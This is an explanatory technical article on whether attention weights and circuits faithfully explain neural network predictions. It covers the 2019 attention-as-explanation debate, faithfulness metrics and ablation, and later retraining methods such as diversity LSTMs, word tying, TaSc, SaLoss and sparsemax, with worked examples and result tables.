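# What the effort to make attention faithful teaches about training neural networks to be interpretable

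## What does it mean for an attention weight or a circuit to explain a model?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, until the outputs are good. Ordinary training does not require the intermediate results to mean anything to a person. Researchers who want to know what a prediction depends on can apply a post-hoc method, which analyses a model after ordinary training. Or they can make the model interpretable by design, building and training it so that people can read some inner part of it directly. This second approach raises the questions of whether the readable part really shows what the output depends on and how much the training reduces performance.

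Between 2019 and about 2022, natural language processing researchers worked on both questions for one component, the attention mechanism. Similar efforts followed on transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. All of this work requires an account of what it means for an internal part of a model to explain a prediction, and much of that account came from a 2019 debate about attention.

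### Attention as a weighted average

The models in that argument were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text word by word and produce a hidden state, a list of numbers, at each position. A bidirectional LSTM runs over the text in both directions, so every hidden state can carry information about the whole sentence. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state hₜ a score sₜ and converts the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

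αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The attention weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. The model uses them to form the weighted average c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, and a final layer computes the prediction from c. The model computes new attention weights for each input, whereas its parameters stay fixed after training.

If the words in the review "a wasted evening" have scores of 0, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A heat map of these weights would show "wasted" in the darkest colour, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of that word.

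Whether the conclusion is right depends on the hidden states. Suppose each one is a single number, where −1 means strongly negative. If every state reflects only its own word, the states might be 0, −1 and 0. The weighted average is then −0.67, and moving all the weight to "evening" would change it to 0. But the LSTM may have mixed the words together, so that the states are −0.8, −1 and −0.9. The weighted average is then −0.96, and moving all the weight to "evening" would change it only to −0.9. The heat map is identical in both cases, but moving the weight changes the prediction substantially only in the first.

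### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. Much earlier work had conflated the two. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the right predictions more often and perform better at their task, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with any prediction. So neither human approval nor improved human performance can measure faithfulness.

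They also warned that researchers should test claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" in the same way they test post-hoc explanations. The warning still applies. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) describes a training penalty that shapes a transformer's attention, and claims that the resulting model has "no gap between explanation and mechanism" because attention contributes directly to the prediction. But attention weights also contribute directly to the prediction in both versions of "a wasted evening", so direct contribution isn't enough to show that there is no gap.

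There are several tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and they can disagree. One common measure, sufficiency, is whether the prediction survives when only the highlighted words are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the prediction weakens when those words are deleted. If a review contains two negative words, each enough by itself for the model to predict a negative review, an explanation that highlights just one of them scores perfectly on sufficiency and zero on comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that these two measures, and a third based on small perturbations of the input, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without naming the test. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for treating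 faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no.

### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained bidirectional LSTMs on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

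For the first test, they computed two importance scores for each word. The gradient score is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in output after deleting the word. They compared each set of scores with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the IMDb film reviews, the mean τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leave-one-out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the mean τ for gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder in which each state depends only on its own word, the mean τ for gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

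*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a fair objection to tests of this kind. Neely and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that low agreement between attention and another importance measure counts against attention only if the other measure is nearly ideal, and they found that many importance measures agree poorly with one another. Jain and Wallace had conceded that gradients are not ground truth. But the contrast between their two encoders is harder to dismiss, because they used the same measure on both. It suggests that the low agreement comes from the mixing of words in the hidden states, as Jain and Wallace also guessed.

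The second test changed the attention weights themselves. Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each example and recorded how far the output moved. They then used an optimiser to find, for each example, attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69, and for many examples the optimiser came close to that maximum.

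In one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste". The optimiser moved it to "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01, so the two words cannot both be the reason for the prediction. Randomly shuffling the attention changed the score by a median of 0.006. The clearest exception to this pattern was hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where moving the attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few telltale words in those records.

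### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the model combines 179 numbers into a single score, and it would be odd if only one combination worked. More importantly, Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. They showed that other weights would give the same output, but not that any trained model would ever produce those weights.

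Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They fixed the attention weights to be equal for every word and retrained. On two news-topic tasks, F1, a measure of classification performance that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One was the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations. Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on SST, a set of single sentences labelled for sentiment. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases varied a good deal from seed to seed, which makes it less surprising that very different alternative weights can be found there.

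Their main experiment replaced the example-by-example search with a second model that used one set of parameters for the whole dataset. They trained it to match the first model's outputs while pushing its attention weights away from the first model's. For each task, the table gives the best F1 among such models whose weights were at least 0.4 away from the originals on average.

| Task | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights | F1, trained alternative | Distance of its weights from the originals (ceiling 0.69) |
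|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

So some complete models perform equally well but have quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this, but added that the weights can move considerably less for a given change in output than the earlier search had indicated.

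"Attention is not not Explanation" also supports the original weights by training a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, with attention weights imposed from outside. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from one of the trained alternatives. The LSTM's weights also did better on the diabetes and SST tasks, but the alternative did just as well on anemia. The original weights clearly carry information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show which words the LSTM itself depended on, because the weights were tested in a different network.

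By the end of 2019, the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but they too cautioned against expecting it to provide the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Nobody in this exchange had trained a model to make its attention faithful. Researchers tried to do that in the following years by retraining LSTMs.

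*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the debate among the early responses to transformers, before research turned to the parts described below. Researchers still use the tests from that debate. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for irregular time series, reports that setting the attention weights of the three least attended variables to zero had almost no effect on the error.

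### The parts of a transformer

For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers pass information. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and a head copies information from one token's stream into another's. By the middle of the network, the stream at the seventh token holds information from many other tokens. As with LSTMs, a large attention weight on that position therefore need not mean that the model depends heavily on the seventh token itself.

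After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through an activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. Each number between the two matrices is an MLP neuron. ReLU, a classic activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are natural candidates for having their own meaning. The coordinates of the residual stream are not, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same outputs.

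Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (roughly, distinct properties of the input) than it has neurons by letting features share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing causes interference, since each active feature partly resembles its neighbours, but features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Superposition remains a hypothesis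 in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Researchers use ablation to find out what depends on a neuron or a head. They replace its activation with something uninformative and observe how the output changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. An activation of zero may never occur in normal operation, so performance could drop because later layers receive unfamiliar input rather than because the part is missing. Mean ablation reduces that risk. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by including in its definition of faithfulness the requirement that training has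 prepared the model for the interventions in the test. Wiegreffe and Pinter had a similar complaint about attention weights that no model would produce. Ablation can also mislead when two heads do the same job, because ablating either one changes little and both look unimportant.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a typical test. Researchers run the model on a sentence it should complete with "Mary", but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from an altered sentence that has a different answer. If the model still produces "Mary", the circuit counts as faithful. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test often replaces the activations on nearly all of them.

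*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns this into a number, using mean ablation:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the whole model scores 0.90 on some task, the fully ablated model 0.50 and the circuit alone 0.86. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.9. Completeness is calculated the same way, but it replaces the circuit's score with the model's score when only the circuit is ablated, and its ideal value is 0. If the model still scores 0.70 without the circuit, completeness is 0.5, and the remaining parts can evidently do much of the task on their own. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful in this sense and still miss part of the mechanism. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language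 Models* (2024) also lists minimality as a criterion, which requires every part of the circuit to be necessary.

All of these scores depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares many variants and argues that the choice of variant partly determines which circuit scores best.

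## How were models retrained so that attention weights mattered, and what did it cost?

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention failed as an explanation because an LSTM mixes the words of a text together in its hidden states. That suggests retraining the model so that its states differ more from one another or stay closer to their own words. Three groups tried this kind of retraining in 2020 and 2021, and in most of their tests the attention weights mattered more afterward. The models usually lost no more than a point or two of accuracy, but on some of these datasets an LSTM gains only a point or two from reading words in context.

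### Hidden states in a narrow cone

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced the problem to hidden states that all point in nearly the same direction. Moving attention among such states barely changes their weighted average, as in the second version of "a wasted evening".

If a two-word text has hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the average (1, 0.08). Swapping the weights reverses the heat map but moves the average by only 0.16, to (1, −0.08). If the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the same swap moves the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a distance of 1.13, or about seven times as far. A final layer could in principle magnify the small difference in the first case, so one also has to check the predictions before concluding from similar states that the weights are irrelevant.

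The paper measures similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states. For a text of T words with hidden states H:

conicity(H) = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄), where h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first pair of states above has a conicity of 0.995 and the second pair 0.71. The second value is above 0 because each state is part of the mean. T perpendicular states of equal length have a conicity of 1/√T, so 0.2 is low for a tweet but high for a thousand-word document. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also calculated the conicity of vectors with random directions, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.30 across datasets.

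The hidden states of the trained LSTMs lay in a narrow cone, with conicity ranging from 0.43 to 0.77. On the diabetes task, which uses very long hospital summaries, conicity was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for random directions.

This may also explain why attention often falls on tokens that look irrelevant. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, the LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11.0% of the tokens. If the state at a full stop summarises the whole sentence, using it can help the model predict, but a reader learns nothing about the words from a heat map that highlights the full stop.

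### Pushing the states apart

The first of the two remedies changes the LSTM itself. At each word, an ordinary LSTM computes a hidden state ĥₜ from the word, the previous hidden state and an internal memory. The orthogonal LSTM then removes the part of ĥₜ that points in the same direction as the sum of all earlier states, mₜ:

hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ · mₜ) / (mₜ · mₜ)] mₜ, where mₜ = h₁ + … + hₜ₋₁

With the numbers from the first example, mₜ is (1, 0.1) and the LSTM's candidate for the second state is (1, −0.1). The subtraction leaves about (0.02, −0.20), which is perpendicular to the first state, so the second state keeps nothing the two had in common. The internal memory doesn't go through this step, so the model can still carry context forward.

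The second remedy leaves the LSTM as it is and adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = −log p(correct answer) + λ · conicity(H)

The coefficient λ sets how much weight training gives to diverse states relative to the task. Mohankumar and colleagues used 0.5 for most datasets, 0.2 for questions about CNN news articles and 0.1 for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Unlike the orthogonal LSTM, this "diversity LSTM" can keep some states aligned if that improves task performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

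Both methods lowered conicity as intended, to between 0.04 and 0.24 in the diversity LSTM and between 0.07 and 0.33 in the orthogonal one. On QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, some of them paraphrases, the diversity LSTM reached 0.04, far below the 0.30 for random directions. Conicity can be that low only if some states point in opposite directions and cancel out.

However, neither method requires the hidden state at "wasted" to describe that word. A model could spread its states apart while the seventh state mainly describes the third word. Attention would then matter for the prediction, but the heat map would still mislead anyone who reads it as showing which words mattered. It is therefore important to distinguish tests of hidden states from tests of words.

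### Tests on twelve datasets

The experiments covered twelve datasets for text classification, natural language inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. One test erased hidden states in order of attention, highest first, until the model changed its decision. On several datasets the ordinary LSTM kept its decision until a large fraction of the states had been erased, so states with little attention were still contributing a good deal. The two new models changed their decisions much sooner. But in paraphrase detection even the new models changed late, perhaps because the task requires the whole sentence. In question answering the ordinary LSTM also changed early, because it attended to the answer words and couldn't give the answer without them.

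The next test repeated Jain and Wallace's shuffling of the attention weights. Shuffling changed the ordinary LSTM's output little on several datasets, but it changed the new models' outputs substantially. This is the least surprising result, because training the states to point in different directions almost guarantees that different weights produce different averages.

Agreement with gradients is a more independent check. Mohankumar and colleagues measured it with Pearson's correlation instead of Kendall's τ because, they argued, τ gives too much influence to the order of unimportant words. Their numbers therefore can't be compared with Jain and Wallace's. The mean correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDb, from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.19 to 0.58 on QQP, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. They report an average relative increase of 65%,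 but more than half of that comes from QQP and one question-answering task, where the correlations started below 0.2.

Another test measured whether attention falls on words sufficient for the prediction. A separate system learned to extract a short passage from which the classifier could still predict correctly. On SST, the share of attention on the extracted words rose from 0.35 to 0.62, although the extracts became shorter. On Amazon, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.40 while the extracts grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so attention was less concentrated on them, relative to their length, than before.

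Finally, 15 computer science graduates compared heat maps from the ordinary and diversity LSTMs on 200 examples from each of four datasets. They preferred the diversity LSTM's map for 72.3% of the examples on Yelp, 62.2% on SNLI, 88.4% on QQP and 99.0% on the simplest question-answering task. The diversity LSTM's attention to punctuation on Yelp had dropped to 3.1%, which must have helped. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such preferences measure plausibility and can't count as evidence of faithfulness. The other tests do support a gain in faithfulness, most clearly at the level of hidden states.

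### How much of the benefit of context survived

The paper describes the accuracy of the new models as comparable to that of the ordinary LSTM. For the diversity LSTM, the relative change ranged from −7.7% to +6.7%. But the ordinary LSTM is only one of the relevant comparisons. The same table includes an MLP with attention, which computes each state from its own word alone. Its states can't mix words at all, so it is free of the problem from the start. The only reason to prefer an LSTM is that it performs better by reading words in context, and the question is how much of that advantage remains after retraining:

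share of the gain kept = (accuracy of the new model − accuracy of the MLP) / (accuracy of the LSTM − accuracy of the MLP)

The accuracies below are from Mohankumar and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them with this formula. The three bAbI tasks are artificial question-answering problems that require one, two or three supporting facts.

| Task | MLP | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Gain kept, diversity | Gain kept, orthogonal |
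|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 80.05 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | −6% | 0% |
| IMDb | 88.29 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 21% | 35% |
| Yelp | 92.85 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 93% | 115% |
| Amazon | 87.88 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 86% | 88% |
| Anemia | 88.27 | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | LSTM gain too small | LSTM gain too small |
| Diabetes | 85.39 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 95% | 24% |
| Hockey or baseball | 87.68 | 93.55 | 91.03 | 92.15 | 57% | 76% |
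| Drug-reaction tweets | 80.60 | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 100% | 40% |
| SNLI | 75.35 | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 56% | 39% |
| QQP | 77.78 | 78.74 | 78.40 | 78.61 | 65% | 86% |
| bAbI, one fact | 42.00 | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 102% | 101% |
| bAbI, two facts | 33.20 | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 101% | 332% |
| bAbI, three facts | 31.60 | 47.70 | 50.90 | 51.20 | 120% | 122% |
| CNN articles | 37.40 | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 81% | 66% |

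On SST, the diversity LSTM scored 1.84 points lower than the ordinary LSTM, which had beaten the MLP by only 1.74 points. This erased the whole gain from context, so anyone who wanted readable attention on SST could have used the simpler MLP without scoring lower. On Amazon, the diversity LSTM lost 0.83 of the 5.85 points gained from context and kept most of the benefit.

Context mattered most on the eight tasks where the ordinary LSTM beat the MLP by more than five points, and the diversity LSTM kept at least 80% of that gain on all of them except the hockey and baseball task. The orthogonal LSTM was less dependable. On Diabetes it scored 87.05, compared with 92.31 for the ordinary LSTM, and kept only a quarter of the gain over the MLP. It also did badly on the tweets. Its constraint applies to every state in every text, whether or not the task needs the shared information. On the anemia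 task, both new models beat the ordinary LSTM by about 1.6 points, so there was no trade-off.

These are single accuracy figures with no measure of variance, and the smaller differences may be noise. The SST test set has 1,821 sentences, so the 0.1 points between the MLP and the diversity LSTM amount to two sentences. At about 80% accuracy, the choice of test sentences alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, and random seeds add more variation. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on SST with five seeds and found a standard deviation of four points in F1. The exact percentages for SST, IMDb and QQP therefore deserve little weight. The five-point drop on Diabetes and the drops on CNN are harder to attribute to chance, but it can't be ruled out without repeated runs.

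### Tying each state to its word

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) traced the cause to the training task. The classification loss depends only on the prediction for the whole text, so an LSTM can encode that prediction in every hidden state without retaining which word was at each position.

They demonstrated this by taking the prediction apart. The final layer is linear and the attention weights add up to 1, so the score for a text is the weighted average of the scores that the final layer would give to each hidden state alone:

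W(Σₜ αₜhₜ) + b = Σₜ αₜ(Whₜ + b)

One test is to put all the attention on a single word and see what the model predicts. If attention is readable, most words should leave the model undecided. But when ordinary LSTMs correctly classified AG News articles as world or business news, they still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887 with all the attention on one word, so nearly any word would have led to the same prediction.

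Tutek and Šnajder tried four changes. Two of them make the word available to the final layer directly: "concat" appends the word's embedding eₜ, the vector that represents the word before the LSTM processes it, to the hidden state, and "residual" adds the two together. "Tying" instead penalises the distance between them:

penalty = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

They chose δ from values between 1 and 30. The fourth change gives the model a second task, masked language modelling, in which it predicts hidden words. They hoped this would make the model keep information about individual words.

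To test whether attention mattered, they replaced the learned weights with equal or shuffled ones and recorded how far F1 fell. The table shows the results of shuffling for one of their two attention mechanisms, averaged over five runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Ordinary: F1 | Fall when shuffled | Concat: F1 | Fall when shuffled | Tying: F1 | Fall when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
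| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.7 | 4.7 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.9 | 2.6 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.3 | 28.2 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 88.3 | 14.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 92.8 | 22.2 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points in this paper and made every model more sensitive to its attention weights. The average probability for a single word on AG News fell to 0.615, so most words no longer contained the model's prediction. The paper has no non-contextual baseline, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from context these models kept.

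Concat made almost no difference to the shuffling test on four of the five tasks, even though every state now included an exact copy of its word. The residual version gave similar results, but it had the highest mutual information (an estimate of how much the hidden state reveals about its word) on most of the datasets. For frequent words in SST, the estimate was 5.06, compared with 4.87 for tying and 2.32 for the ordinary model. So giving each state information about its own word isn't enough to make the attention weights matter. The residual model's states had that information and, it seems, still carried the shared verdict. Tying worked better because it also penalises whatever else is in the state.

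A large fall in F1 doesn't show that each weight was a good measure of its word's importance. On anemia, with the other attention mechanism, equal weights reduced the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to zero, meaning that it no longer identified any positive case correctly. That can happen when all the scores move across the decision threshold together. Tutek and Šnajder regarded sensitivity to the weights only as a sign that fewer alternative explanations remain, and they said that their methods were not foolproof. They also defined the relevant words as those that a human reader would judge relevant, which brings plausibility back into the definition of faithfulness.

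In an appendix, Tutek and Šnajder increased the number of LSTM layers. Ordinary models became steadily less sensitive to their attention weights on IMDb, where shuffling the weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The benefit of tying also shrank, from 43.3 to 41.1 to 21.3. The pattern was less regular on other tasks, and masked language modelling had by far its strongest effect on IMDb with three layers. They called these results far from conclusive. Still, more layers give information from different words more opportunities to mix, and transformers usually have many more than three.

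### Adding word scores to attention

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the hidden states alone. Their method, TaSc (task-scaling), borrows from bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order and learn one fixed weight for each word in the vocabulary. It multiplies each term of the weighted average by a score r(xₜ) that depends only on the word:

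c = Σₜ αₜ r(xₜ) hₜ

The simplest version learns one number for each vocabulary word, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and sums the entries of the result to get the word's score. A second version learns a separate number for each dimension of the embedding, and a third passes the embedding through a small convolutional network. "Wasted" can therefore have a high score in every review, regardless of what the LSTM has mixed into the word's hidden state.

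Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text itself, which tests the importance of words more directly than erasing hidden states does. They ranked the words by importance and measured what fraction they had to delete before the prediction changed. A good ranking needs fewer deletions. They used two main rankings, one by the attention weight and one by the attention weight multiplied by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that weight.

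With the gradient included, the simplest version of TaSc reduced the fraction of words that had to be deleted to change a prediction from 0.32 to 0.17 for one attention mechanism and from 0.41 to 0.21 for the other, averaged over five datasets and five kinds of encoder. On the hospital records, which average 2,180 words, the model changed its prediction after about 44 deletions instead of 220. With attention weights alone, the fraction fell much less, from 0.44 to 0.39 and from 0.60 to 0.52. Attention weights alone did worse with TaSc than without it when only the top word was deleted. The share of predictions that changed fell from 8.4% to 7.3% and from 5.4% to 4.3%.

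The difference arises because the gradient includes the word score and the attention weight doesn't. Suppose "wasted" has an attention weight of 0.3 and a word score of 4, while "evening" has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.5. A heat map of attention would highlight "evening" more, but the model multiplies the hidden state of "wasted" by 1.2 and that of "evening" by 0.3. TaSc therefore improved an explanation that uses attention, but it made the attention weight itself a less complete account of what the model does with a word.

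The effect on performance depended on the encoder. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, stayed level or rose slightly for most of the older encoders. On SST the LSTM rose from 0.75–0.76 to 0.79 with the simplest version. BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released in 2018, fell from 0.90–0.91 to 0.88–0.89, and to as low as 0.85 with the version that weights each dimension separately. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of at most 0.01, so BERT's drop is probably real.

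The same table changes how to interpret the diversity LSTM's result on SST. Without TaSc, the LSTM scored 0.75–0.76 on SST and the non-contextual MLP scored 0.76. The LSTM gained nothing from context in these experiments, while BERT gained about 15 points. Many of the LSTM studies therefore measured how much performance was lost by making attention readable in models that had little contextual understanding to lose.

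### Attempts on pretrained transformers

In their TaSc experiments with BERT, Chrysostomou and Aletras placed a new attention layer on top of the model's hidden states and tested that layer's weights. They left BERT's own attention heads for future work.

They came closer to those heads in *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), which introduced a training penalty called SaLoss. For each text, a keyword-extraction algorithm called TextRank first scores the words by how they are linked to their neighbours, without any knowledge of the task. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, then penalises the distance between these scores σ and the attention weights α in the last layer, averaged over its heads:

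loss = classification loss + λ · KL(α, σ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ was only 0.001 or 0.0001. The attention is that of a special token that BERT-style models place at the start of the text and use for classification.

The tests used BERT and two related models on five datasets. Macro F1 stayed the same on three datasets and fell by 0.01 and 0.02 on the other two, which is within the spread between runs. In 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and ranking method, a smaller fraction of the words had to be deleted before the prediction changed. For plain attention on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, that fraction fell from 0.40, hardly better than the 0.44 for a random order, to 0.19. The exception was plain attention on AG News, where it rose from 0.43 to 0.53.

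A second experiment trained new classifiers on only the words that received the most attention. With 20% of the words from SST, F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.87 when the words came from a SaLoss model. The gain disappeared when Chrysostomou and Aletras replaced the TextRank scores with equal scores for all words. The experiment shows that SaLoss selects words that are useful for the task but, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's use of a simpler network, it can't show that the original model relied on them.

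The deletion results for both TaSc and SaLoss are ambiguous, because the fraction of words that had to be deleted to change a prediction also fell for ranking methods that don't use attention. With an LSTM on the drug-reaction tweets, for example, TaSc reduced this fraction from 0.80 to 0.34 for integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients between an empty input and the real one. The retrained models may rely on fewer words, which any good ranking method can then find, or they may change their predictions more easily whichever words are deleted. Deleting random words from each retrained model's input would help to separate these explanations, because an unstable model would also change its predictions after fewer random deletions.

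Jukić and colleagues applied the two LSTM penalties to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that tying, which ties each hidden state to its word, helped more than conicity, which only spreads the states apart. They measured how well four post-hoc methods agreed about which words mattered, reasoning that mixed hidden states would make those methods unreliable too, but they didn't test the attention weights. On SST, the average correlation between methods rose from 0.28 to 0.60 with tying but stayed at 0.27 with conicity. Tying also did better on the other three datasets, and conicity clearly improved agreement on only one of those.

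F1 changed little. With tying, it fell by 0.01 on two datasets, stayed level on one and rose by 0.02 on IMDb. But the experiment partly guaranteed this, because Jukić and colleagues picked the strongest penalty that kept F1 within three points of the ordinary model's on validation data. The reported figures show how much agreement is possible within that limit, but not how removing the mixing altogether would affect F1. Jukić and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, since several methods can agree and be wrong.

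All of these experiments on transformers added something during fine-tuning, and none retrained a language model from scratch to make the attention in every layer readable. Work on the idea continued for a while, including Tutek and Šnajder's *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (2022), but none of the methods seems to have become a regular part of training transformers. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey that now covers papers up to 2025, discusses the orthogonal and diversity LSTMs and SaLoss in an appendix on earlier language-processing research. Its main text covers document ranking and systems that retrieve documents before generating an answer.

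## Did sparse, human-guided or hard-selected attention explain predictions better?

The diversity LSTM and most of the other methods in the last section changed what the attention weights multiply. Other researchers changed which words received attention. They set most attention weights to exactly zero, trained the weights to match words that people had marked as important, or withheld the unselected words from the part of the model that makes the prediction. Sparse attention barely reduced accuracy but didn't identify the important words more reliably. Human guidance made attention much more faithful on one dataset, but on another, attention was still worse than chance. Withholding the unselected words guarantees that the half of the model that makes the prediction doesn't use them, but it guarantees nothing about the half that selects the words.

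### Attention weights of exactly zero

Softmax gives every word some attention, because an exponential is never zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement, sparsemax, that subtracts a threshold τ from every score and turns negative results into zero:

αₜ = max(0, sₜ − τ)

The threshold is the value that makes the attention weights add up to 1. In "a wasted evening", the scores of 0, 2 and 1 gave softmax weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The threshold for these scores is 1, so the sparsemax weights are 0, 1 and 0. If the score of "evening" rose to 1.5, the threshold would be 1.25 and the sparsemax weights would be 0, 0.75 and 0.25, while softmax would still give "a" a weight of 0.08.

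Sparse attention is different from weight sparsity, where most of the model's parameters are zero for every input.

Sparsemax has little effect on accuracy. On SNLI, Martins and Astudillo's model scored 82.20% with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) compared the two functions on five datasets, and the largest loss with sparsemax was 0.27 points, on IMDb.

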